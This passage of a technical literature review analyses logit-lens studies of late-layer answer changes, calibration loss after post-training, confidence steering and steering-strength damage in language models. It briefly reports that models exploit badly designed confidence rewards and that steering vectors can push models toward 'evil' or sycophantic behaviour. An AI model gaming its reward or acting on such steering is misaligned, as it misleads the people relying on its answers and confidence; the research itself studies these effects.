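CALRD restores any intermediate answer that has lost much of its probability, whether that answer was right or wrong. In both benchmarks the text is false by design, which favours such a rule. But CALRD also helped on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture and includes no misleading text. It raised LLaVA-1.6's F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, from 85.4 to 88.2.

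Late layers can also favour what a model learned in training over what an image shows. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures altered to change the familiar number of objects or parts. When Qwen models still gave the familiar number, a classifier trained on an intermediate layer assigned more than 50% probability to the true count in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion one. These shares may overstate how often the true count was the model's leading answer at that layer, because a trained classifier can pick up information that the model does not use.

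Overall accuracy can hide the changes that late layers make to answers. In *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), reading image models' answers at around layer 18 was about as accurate overall as running every layer. On the items with a conflict, though, the earlier answer followed the image more often than the final answer did.

### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

The strongest evidence of rescue is in Deng (2026), *Wrong Before Right*. Deng wrote 278 pairs of short contexts. Both contexts in a pair have the same two candidate answers, and they differ only in a detail, such as a negation, that reverses which answer is right. Deng tested 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which got at least 97% of the pairs right.

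For each context, Deng used the logit lens to compute the margin between the two candidate answers at every layer, and then subtracted one context's margin from the other's. Suppose one context states that visitors may enter and the other that they may not, and the candidates are "yes" and "no":

| | Margin for "yes" if visitors may enter | Margin for "yes" if they may not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
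| Middle layer | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Last layer | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |

In the middle layer, the model favours "yes" in both contexts, and slightly more in the one where "yes" is wrong. Deng calls this reversal the *wrong-dip* and measures it where it is largest between 25% and 90% of the model's depth. In this example, it is 0.5.

The subtraction is useful because an intermediate answer may be just a default. When Gupta and colleagues traced sentiment questions through Pythia-6.9B, the leading label was on average "positive" until the last layer. Subtracting cancels such a default because it affects both contexts equally. In the example, the difference shows that the negation has pushed the prediction in the wrong direction. This is a weaker conclusion than Deng's claim that the model "transiently commits to the incorrect" answer, since the intermediate answer is wrong in only one of the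 two contexts.

Deng checked the lens readings by copying the intermediate state into a neutral prompt and letting the model continue from there. Across 12 Qwen2.5 models, the copied state pushed the model towards the wrong token. The check also showed that the logit lens was badly wrong for Llama. It gave an average wrong-dip of 0.72, about thirty times the 0.023 that Deng measured with copied states, so on the lens readings alone, Llama would have seemed to depend heavily on rescue. The tuned lens understated the dip when Deng trained it on the same kind of sentences as the test, probably because it had learned to predict the final answer. The dip returned with a tuned lens trained on general text.

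If late layers rescue these answers, removing them should mostly harm the pairs with a large dip. Deng removed everything that the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream, while keeping the final normalization. Besides the original pairs, Deng used 200 pairs that test who did what to whom, a task called role binding. The table compares the third of the pairs with the largest dip to the third with the smallest:

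| Model and task | Answers flipped, largest dip | Answers flipped, smallest dip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, negation and similar | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, role binding | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0% |

The dip, measured on the intact model, thus identified the answers most at risk. However, the groups are small, with at most 67 role-binding pairs in each third, so the largest contrast is between fewer than 20 flipped pairs and about two.

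About 70% of the high-dip pairs in role binding also survived the removal, so the last 15% of layers cannot have been essential to those answers. Deng's other measurements suggest this is because most of the turnaround happened earlier, at 53–64% of the model's depth, where the difference between the two margins last had the wrong sign on average. Late layers rescue some answers, but many are corrected nearer the middle of the network.

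Deng's results suggest that the dip does more than identify answers with a narrow final margin, which any damage would flip. Under quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, the dip hardly predicted which answers flipped (correlations of 0.06 to 0.12), whereas a narrow final margin predicted them moderately well (−0.30 to −0.35 between margin and flipping). Comparing late-layer removal on pairs with equal final margins would test this more directly.

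Longer, more natural texts gave mixed results. When Deng scored whole answer phrases, removing the late contributions flipped 48% of the high-dip answers in Qwen2.5-7B and none of the low-dip ones. When the model wrote its answer freely, the difference between the two groups was smaller and not statistically significant.

Models can also learn to answer correctly while favouring the wrong answer less in their middle layers. Deng fine-tuned Qwen models with an added penalty for favouring it there. This reduced the dip, measured with copied states, by 67–70%. Accuracy was about as high as after ordinary fine-tuning, which had made the dip larger in the same models.

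In some tasks, the late layers produce the first answer instead of correcting an earlier one. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) traced additions through a model in which the correct sum of large numbers appeared only around layers 35 to 40, and its probability jumped again at layer 44, the last layer. For smaller numbers, the sum appeared as early as layer 26. Before the sum appeared, the model's most probable numbers were unrelated to it.

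### Confidence and the layer where an answer settles

If confident answers are already settled before the late layers, those layers have fewer chances to correct a wrong answer or override a right one. Two studies seem to disagree about this.

Mikami and Yanaka (2026), in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, asked models whether one Japanese sentence follows from another when the answer depends on small words such as *mo* ("also") and *shika* ("only"). They measured confidence as the top probability at the last layer, counting only the labels "yes", "no" and "unknown". For each question they found the *earliest decisive layer*, the first layer from which the leading label stays the same. In all five models, more confident answers tended to settle earlier. The rank correlation between confidence and the decisive layer ranged from −0.18 to −0.77 and was strongest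 in Llama-3.1-70B, which is larger than most models in this literature.

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, found that certain and uncertain predictions follow similar paths. They counted a prediction as uncertain if the model answered the question wrongly. They applied the tuned lens to five models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters on 11 multiple-choice datasets. In each model, the probability of the eventual answer rose abruptly at about the same layers for both groups.

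| | Mikami and Yanaka | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as uncertain | Low top probability at the last layer | A wrong answer |
| Reading of each layer | Logits of the three labels | Tuned lens |
| Main comparison | Confidence and settling layer, question by question | Average path of right and wrong answers |
| Result | Confident answers settle earlier | Paths rise at similar layers |

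The two definitions classify some answers in opposite ways. Swallow-3.1-70B, one of the models in the Japanese study, gave 96 wrong answers with a top probability above 0.95. Mikami and Yanaka would count these as confident, while Kim and colleagues would count them as uncertain. More than 90% of the 96 involved either an unstated assumption or two sentences that look alike but differ in meaning.

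The results also agree more than the summaries suggest. Kim and colleagues correlated wrong answers with the settling layer for each model and dataset, and found that wrong answers usually settled slightly later. Of the 85 correlations in their table, 81 are positive and 58 are below 0.3. (They report these shares as 97% and 80% in the text, somewhat higher than in the table.) An effect this weak is hard to see in curves averaged over thousands of questions. The tuned lens may also hide part of it, since it tends to predict the final answer early.

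The correlation in the Japanese study is also to be expected. If two labels are nearly tied at the end, a tiny change in the last layers can switch the leader, so the decisive layer is likely to be late. Overturning a large final lead takes a bigger change. Difficulty may also contribute. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), image models switched between "yes" and "no" across layers more often, and had lower final confidence, when an object was less prominent in the picture.

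Neither study tests whether confidence before the late layers predicts if their changes help, so neither can locate a crossover.

*LEV* (2026) comes closest to such a test. It examines looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly, so a developer can compare the answer after one pass with the answer after several. Confidence after few passes predicted fairly well whether an answer was wrong, but poorly whether more passes would fix a wrong answer. The paper measures how well confidence separates two groups of answers by the chance that it correctly ranks a random pair, one from each group (0.5 is guessing). Confidence scored 0.67 to 0.83 at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only 0.46 to 0.61 at separating the wrong answers that more passes would fix from those they would not.

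The same problem appears in ordinary models. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models factual questions and looked for near misses, where the model answers an open question wrongly but reliably picks the right option from a list. Confidence, measured as the average log probability of the reply, distinguished near misses from real gaps in knowledge with a score of 0.49 to 0.66. The similarity between the model's state and its average state for the right answer was a better signal, scoring 0.75 to 0.82 as early as the layer where answers become readable, 47–71% of the way through the network. Unlike confidence, this similarity can only be computed if the right answer is known.

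High confidence does not guarantee that an intermediate answer should be kept, either. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) found that at layer 4 of BERT-large, an older 24-layer model, about 12% of answers to a two-way question were wrong even though the model gave them a probability above 0.7.

### What decides the direction

The same layers can produce both outcomes. In *FADE* (2026), the MLPs in layers 16 to 22 of an image model moved the prediction towards the right answer by 8.4 on average when the final answer was correct, and away from it by 3.5 when it was wrong. The comparison covers only 40 correct and 10 wrong answers, and grouping them by outcome exaggerates the contrast, as it did for the transitions in LLaVA-1.6. Still, it fits the pattern in GPT-J, whose late heads copy labels from similar examples whether or not the labels are true. Whether late layers help or harm often depends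 on whether the source they favour is reliable. In the studies above, that source was the examples in the prompt, a description of a picture or knowledge from training.

The kind of conflict is therefore a better predictor than confidence of whether late layers will rescue or overrule an answer. They often overrule a right answer when the prompt contains false examples or a false description, and are more likely to rescue a wrong one when the answer depends on a negation or on who did what to whom. The outcome also depends on the model. Copied states gave Llama almost no wrong-dip on negation, but a substantial one (0.29) on role binding. *Spotlight and Shadow* (2026) found that the rate of invented objects fell with depth in LLaVA-1.5 but rose again in the deeper layers of LLaVA-NeXT.

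Many errors involve neither rescue nor overruling. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) traced 73 wrong answers in an audio language model. Of these, 58.9% had formed within the first 20% of the layers, and 84.9% before the output layer. For most of them there was probably no right answer to restore. Restoring one token may also not be enough. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) recovered the correct first token of answers that models had got wrong, but most of the complete answers were still wrong.

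When a confident intermediate answer loses its lead, the later layers could be overruling a right answer or correcting a wrong one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that confident errors and correct facts settle through the same late process, with no earlier warning in the logit-lens readings. CALRD would treat overruling and correction alike, because it measures only how much probability the earlier answer has lost. If the middle layers confidently favour the wrong answer, CALRD could restore it after the later layers have corrected it. To avoid this, it would need evidence about which source to trust, such as signs that the text contradicts the picture and that the picture is clear.

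## How calibration changes in the last layers, after post-training and when confidence is steered

Late layers can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tested whether these changes bring confidence closer to accuracy. They applied the logit lens after each of the 32 layers of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and computed accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. They used the top probability as the measure of confidence.

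On the humanities questions, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until layer 22 and levelled off by layer 26. ECE rose from layer 25 to layer 28, because confidence had overtaken accuracy, then fell until layer 31. Joshi and colleagues call the fall a confidence correction phase, and found similar trends in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Phi-2's final ECE was 0.03 on social science, 0.06 on science and engineering, and either 0.035 or 0.085 on the humanities, where the paper's charts disagree. The phase was clearest on questions that test knowledge. On reasoning tasks, accuracy kept rising gradually, which makes a change in calibration hard to separate from a change in the answers.

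The overconfidence at layer 28 does no harm in normal use, since nobody sees that layer's prediction, but it matters to developers who save computation by stopping before the final layer. An answer taken from layer 27 would be about as accurate as the final one, but its probabilities would be too high.

Entropy neurons write to the weakest directions of the unembedding matrix, so Joshi and colleagues also tested whether those directions matter. They deleted the weakest 5%, 10% and 15% of directions. Accuracy stayed about the same, and calibration error rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. This test provides little evidence about entropy neurons, because they act by lengthening the residual vector before the final normalization, and deleting directions from the unembedding leaves that effect intact.

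They then looked for a direction in the residual stream that improves calibration. If A(i) is the state after layer i, the step that the layer takes, scaled to length 1, is

c(i) = (A(i) − A(i−1)) / ‖A(i) − A(i−1)‖,

and the *calibration direction* is the average of c(29), c(30) and c(31). Adding a small multiple of it to the residual stream lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed on humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but the method did not carry over to Mistral or Llama-2. By construction, this direction is what the last three layers add on average anyway. The experiment suggests that Phi-2 benefits from more of that correction, or from getting it sooner, and does not isolate a separate mechanism for confidence.

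Results from Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, are more consistent with the last layers lowering confidence by a similar amount on every confident answer than with them lowering it mainly on doubtful ones. They asked three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake. On the original articles, expected calibration error (ECE) rose and then fell in the upper layers for every model and dataset. Llama-3-8B finished with 86.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.016 on one of the datasets.

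Singh and colleagues repeated the test with rewritten articles, in which fake news imitated CNN or *The New York Times* and real news imitated a tabloid. Llama's average accuracy fell to 49%, and its ECE rose to 0.335. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence must have fallen from about 0.87 to at most 0.82, while accuracy nearly halved. The paper says confidence on the rewritten articles stayed near 0.95 in the upper layers, but this cannot be true of the last layer. The last layers may therefore have lowered confidence as usual, but by far too little for articles on which the model was wrong half the time.

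Sensational and emotional rewrites raised ECE by 0.22 to 0.40, while neutral ones changed it by −0.03 to +0.10. Singh and colleagues have not ruled out that sensational rewrites would make the models worse at any task, including ones unrelated to truth.

### More confident errors after post-training

A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on example conversations, then training it on people's preferences between replies, and often rewarding it for answers a program can check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training makes their calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

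*The Alignment Paradox* measured the damage on 22,267 open-ended factual questions. It defines confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and counts an answer as confident if that mean is at least 0.95. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong confident answers.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers that were right |
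|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% → 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% → 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 97% → 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97% → 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% → 77% |

When a base model was at least 95% confident, it was right about as often as its confidence implied. The post-trained models gave many more confident answers, both right and wrong, and their confidence was a less reliable sign that an answer was right. The size of the increase is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives quite different counts for the same models. Accuracy rises after post-training in that table but falls by 8 to 11 points in the main results. In both tables, though, the number of confident errors increases at least tenfold.

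Part of the increase in confident errors after post-training comes from the chat format. The post-trained Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors in the chat format and 864 when the prompt was a plain question, while the base model made 63. The changed weights explain about half of its increase. The same calculation gives about a third for Qwen3-8B and a seventh for Llama-3-8B, which contradicts the paper's claim that the weights account for most of the effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes a related effect of format, in which post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

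The developers of Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, published the model after each stage of its training, so the increase can be followed step by step:

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were right | Entropy at the first answer token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 96% | 3.63 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 258 | 92% | 2.82 |
| After preference training | 621 | 88% | 2.15 |
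| After rewards for checkable answers | 852 | 87% | 1.94 |

The confidence appears late in the network. In Mistral-7B, the logit margin stayed at or below 0.3 through layer 26 of 32, then passed 4 within three layers, starting at about 85% of the depth. The timing of this jump is more informative than its size, which is partly a result of selection. These answers all had a final confidence of at least 0.95, and the logit of a token with a probability of 0.95 must exceed the runner-up's by at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

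Post-training also affects earlier layers. At layer 16, entropy was already 2.7 standard deviations lower in the post-trained models than in the base models. The middle layers also contain some signs of error that the logit lens does not detect. A classifier trained on layer 16 of a preference-trained Mistral-7B ranked a correct confident answer above a wrong one 77% of the time.

### Contrasting late layers with early ones

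If an error takes shape in the last few layers, a comparison with an earlier layer might expose it. DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", uses such a comparison to choose each token. The version in *The Alignment Paradox* is

new logits = final logits − α × earlier logits, with α = 0.2.

Suppose the final logits are 5.0 for "Warsaw" and 4.5 for "Poland", and an earlier layer's logits are 1.0 and 4.0. The new logits are 4.8 and 3.7, so Warsaw's lead grows from 0.5 to 1.1. DoLa strengthens the changes made by the late layers, while CALRD, the method for conflicts between images and text, moves the prediction back towards an earlier layer. DoLa should therefore help when the late layers add a missing fact and hurt when they replace a right answer.

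DoLa can do little about a confident error that forms in the late layers. If the wrong answer leads by 4 at the final layer and by 0.3 at the earlier layer used for contrast, DoLa reduces the lead only to 3.94. In Llama-3-8B, it reduced the number of confident errors from 324 to 297 (8.3%) while keeping 97.1% of the confident right answers. A stronger contrast with layer 20 of Mistral-7B corrected 22 of 200 confident errors but made 16 of 200 right answers wrong.

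The other methods that work without retraining removed even fewer of Llama-3-8B's confident errors. Taking a vote among ten sampled answers removed 6.8%. Voting depends on errors varying from sample to sample, but about two thirds of Mistral-7B's confident errors recurred when it answered again with some randomness. Instructing Llama-3-8B to admit doubt removed 5.6% of its confident errors, but also more than a third of its right answers. Asking it to check its own answer removed 4.9% of the errors and nearly a fifth of the right answers.

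Often there was no suppressed correct answer to recover. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42, compared with 6 on ordinary trivia.

### Why the training loss matters

Base models learn by minimizing log loss (cross-entropy) on the next token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why this tends to produce calibrated answers. Any miscalibrated model can reduce its log loss by adjusting its confidence. For example, a model that gives its answers a probability of 0.95 but is right 85% of the time can reduce its loss by lowering that probability to 0.85.

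The general argument is short. Take all questions on which the model gives its preferred answer a probability c, and let a be its accuracy on them. Multiplying the odds of the preferred answer by e^t changes the average log loss by

ln(1 − c + c·e^t) − t·a.

At t = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a. If the model is too confident, c is larger than a, and a small negative t lowers the loss. If c equals a, the expression is at its minimum and no such adjustment helps. Nakkiran and colleagues prove, for whole answers as well as single tokens, that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss.

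Connecting this to real models takes two more steps, which have only partial proofs. First, pretraining has to find all the improvements that are easy to learn. Second, the model has to be able to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer, since otherwise it cannot adjust its first tokens to those probabilities.

To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Base models that reasoned in writing before answering mathematics questions were underconfident. This fits the theory, because a model cannot predict its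 final answer before it has worked out the solution.

Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version with additional preference training. But Tülu 3 made four times as many confident errors after fine-tuning on examples as before, so training with log loss doesn't guarantee good calibration. The theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and conversations written for an assistant may differ a lot from obscure factual questions.

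Reinforcement learning usually gives the model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is the mean probability of the correct answer, which is not a proper score and favours overconfidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this reward encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems raised its average confidence, and its calibration error on a competition test grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

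Preference training has a similar problem. The common method, DPO (direct preference optimization), uses pairs of replies and minimizes −ln σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and Δ measures how far training has raised the preferred reply's log probability relative to the other's. This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so it doesn't limit how certain the model becomes. *The Alignment Paradox* proposes a ceiling on βΔ, set lower where the original model was unsure. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the ceiling and 2,409 without it. After one pass the difference was only 39, so the ceiling helps mainly when training runs unusually long. Even after eight passes, ECE was only slightly lower with the ceiling, at 0.33 compared with 0.39 under ordinary DPO.

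A different reward can restore the incentive for calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues in which the model states a confidence q with its answer. The model earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, its best choice is q = p, which earns p² on average, so the model gains from being both accurate and honest about its confidence. A penalty based on log loss would not work, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 points for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit badly designed rewards, and that their accuracy then drops most on harder questions.

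### Steering stated confidence

Adding vectors to a model's activations while it runs can also change its confidence without retraining, sometimes unintentionally. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) tested a method that steers attention heads to make answers more truthful. In Gemma-2-9B, the method kept accuracy competitive but made calibration significantly worse. In Mistral-7B, it severely damaged both accuracy and calibration.

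Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, steered the confidence a model states in words, which can differ from its token probabilities. Two models with 3 billion parameters each answered a question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. To find out what inflates the rating, Zhao and colleagues took confident errors and replaced the model's answer in the prompt with the true one. For example, when a model gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", they changed it to "politician". They kept the cases where the swap sharply lowered the rating and identified the ten MLPs and attention heads most responsible for the inflated rating.

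Each of these components has an overconfidence direction v, the average difference between its output before and after the swap. The experimenters subtract αv from the component's output while the model rates an answer it has already written, so steering can affect only the rating. The table gives results on PopQA. The Brier score here compares the stated confidence with whether the answer was right. Lower is better for both scores.

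| Steering strength α | Qwen2.5-3B, ECE | Qwen2.5-3B, Brier | Llama-3.2-3B, ECE | Llama-3.2-3B, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Both models were best calibrated at a moderate steering strength. Beyond it, calibration got somewhat worse in Qwen and nearly levelled off in Llama. Both were still much better calibrated at 0.8 than without steering, so steering did not cross over from helping to hurting. The best strength also varied with the task. On MMLU, Llama's ECE was still falling at 0.8.

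For Llama on PopQA, the best steering strength is 0.6 by ECE and 0.5 by the Brier score. ECE can be low even if nearly every answer gets the same rating, but the Brier score also improves when right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 probably made the ratings less informative about individual answers, even though they became more accurate on average.

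A control experiment suggests that the direction has little to do with errors. Replacing the model's answer with the true answer, another plausible wrong answer, or an unrelated phrase such as "board game" lowered the internal preference for high ratings by about the same amount. The components seem to raise confidence in whatever the model itself has said. Subtracting v helps because these models rate their answers far too highly overall.

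For the same reason, Platt scaling, a simpler remedy, works at least as well. It fits a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy, using questions with known answers. In all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report, it had a lower ECE than the best steering strength. For Qwen on Google search questions, ECE was 0.016 with Platt scaling and 0.103 with steering. They present steering as evidence about the mechanism and do not claim that it beats such methods. The mechanism also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering at a strength of 0.6 lowered ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068.

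### Steering a model to answer or abstain

A model's confidence matters in practice when the model can decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B difficult factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions.

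The steering vector was the average internal state on 25 questions where the best answer led the abstain option by a lot, minus the average on 25 where it led by little. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so accuracy could not explain the contrast. The vector was scaled to 3% of the residual stream's length and multiplied by up to 2 in either direction. From the strongest steering towards low confidence to the strongest towards high confidence, abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

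Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect on abstention to a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model always chose its most probable option and so abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than every answer. Confidence in that option is therefore almost the same thing as the decision to abstain, and a shift of confidence between it and the answers will explain most of the effect under almost any mechanism.

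The fall in accuracy looks small, but the model was also answering nearly three times as many questions. As shares of all questions, the results are:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest steering towards low confidence | 19.8% | 13.7% | 66.5% |
| Strongest steering towards high confidence | 49.9% | 43.1% | 7.0% |
| Difference (percentage points) | +30.1 | +29.4 | −59.5 |

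Steering the model towards confidence added 30.1 right answers and 29.4 wrong ones per 100 questions. If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, steering raises the total score only when k is below about 1.02. With no penalty for wrong answers, the score rises from 19.8 to 49.9 points per 100 questions. With a penalty of 3 points, as might apply in medicine, it falls from −21 to −79, and the model would score higher by abstaining every time.

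Accuracy fell so little because Gemma's confidence poorly predicts which of these questions it answers correctly. Even after calibration, when one of its chosen answers was right and another was wrong, the right one had the higher probability only 62% of the time. Gemma therefore got the questions added by making it more willing to answer right almost as often as the earlier ones.

GPT-4o's confidence was more informative, with a corresponding figure of 90%, but it still lost many right answers by abstaining. When it had to answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right and 36.3% wrong. When it could abstain, and without steering, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. It therefore gave up 33.7 points of right answers to avoid 22.9 points of wrong ones, which improves its overall score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about 1.5 times the reward for a right one.

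## How steering strength turns a useful push into damage

When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B to answer or abstain, the vector they added was at most 6% as long as the residual stream. A much longer vector can ruin the generated text. Steering can therefore cross over from useful to damaging when only its strength, α, changes and the model, the prompt and the vector's direction stay the same. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains this crossover mathematically for a simplified model and tests the resulting predictions on eleven real models.

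### Why the gains flatten while the loss keeps growing

The simplified model turns its internal state h directly into logits, with no later layers and no normalization. It has also learned the next-token probabilities of its training text exactly. The steering vector v is again a difference of averages, here between texts that express a target concept, such as joy, and texts that don't. Adding αv changes the probability of each token z from p(z) to

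p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(k)·exp(αM(k)),

where the sum runs over all tokens k. M(z) is the average log probability of z after the joyful texts minus its average log probability after the others. If a token typically has a probability of 0.20 after joyful texts and 0.02 after the others, M is ln 10, or 2.3.

The slope of this curve is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z)·(M(z) − M̄(α)),

where M̄(α) is the average of M, weighted by the steered model's own probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its M is above this average. Steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average rises and overtakes one token after another. Most tokens therefore reach a peak at some strength and then decline, and only those with the highest M gain throughout.

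Let F be the combined probability of all the joy words. Its slope is

dF/dα = F(1 − F)(M̄_joy − M̄_other),

where the last two terms are the averages of M among the joy words and among all other words. As F approaches one, the factor 1 − F approaches zero, so the gain flattens. The log loss on ordinary text behaves differently. Its slope is M̄(α) − M̄(0), averaged over contexts, which starts at zero and keeps increasing. For small α, the loss rises by about ½α² times the average variance of M, so doubling a small α quadruples the loss it adds.

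For example, suppose that a model can continue a prompt with "tired" (M = −1), "happy" (M = 1) or "ecstatic" (M = 2):

| α | tired | happy | ecstatic | Both joy words | Change in log loss, case A | Change in log loss, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.77 | +0.50 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.97 | +1.80 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.996 | +3.46 | +0.47 |
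| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.9997 | +5.38 | +1.40 |

In case A, the unsteered probabilities are exactly right. Raising α from 0 to 1 adds 47 percentage points to the probability of the joy words and increases the loss by 0.50 nats. Raising it from 3 to 4 adds less than half a point and increases the loss by another 1.92 nats.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily makes a model worse overall depends on their assumption that the unsteered model was perfect. In case B, the correct probabilities are those in the row for α = 1, so the unsteered model gives the joy words too little probability. Steering improves log loss up to α = 1, but beyond about α = 2.3 the loss is worse than with no steering. Confidence cannot explain this crossover, because the model starts from the same probabilities in every row. Case B may resemble Zhao and colleagues' experiment on stated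 confidence, where a moderate strength worked best for a model that had been far too confident.

Higher log loss on ordinary text can reflect the intended effect of steering as well as damage. A model steered to be more joyful than its training text should predict that text less well, so a fair test also needs scores for coherence and ability.

### What happens in real models

In a real transformer, the loss eventually stops rising as α increases. When αv is much longer than everything else in the residual stream, the final normalization leaves little besides the direction of v, so the logits depend on v and not the prompt. The model is useless by that point, so the high strengths where the loss levels off are not safe to use.

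Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, using steering vectors for twelve concepts. Log loss on a million tokens of web text rose as the steering strength α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths, as predicted. At α = 200, the most probable next tokens for the joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU also fell as they strengthened a vector for "evil".

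The predicted S-shaped curve for the target concept appeared less reliably, especially with steering at early layers. In one case, the score for "evil" rose too soon because the language model judging the texts counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of this early rise.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured how steering strength affected 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, punctuation habits, impersonations of famous scientists, and failings such as sycophancy. Bas and Novak added each behaviour's steering vector at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

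As steering strength increased, the score for the target behaviour on average rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths. A minority of behaviours, mostly style and formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. The steering averages may include trials at strengths far above the best one, which would make a well-chosen strength look more damaging than it is.

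The best steering strength varied with the behaviour, but the paper is inconsistent about which behaviours respond best. Stock characters reach higher peaks than personality traits in its description of the strength curves, but they score much lower than traits in its comparison with prompting, at 67.1 against 90.8. Impersonations did worst in both analyses. They scored 51.4 with steering and 89.1 when Bas and Novak prompted the same model.

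The S-shaped curve in the first study never falls, while the behaviour score in the second does. Different scoring probably explains much of this. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in nonsensical text, so a model that endlessly repeats "happiness" gets the top score for joy.

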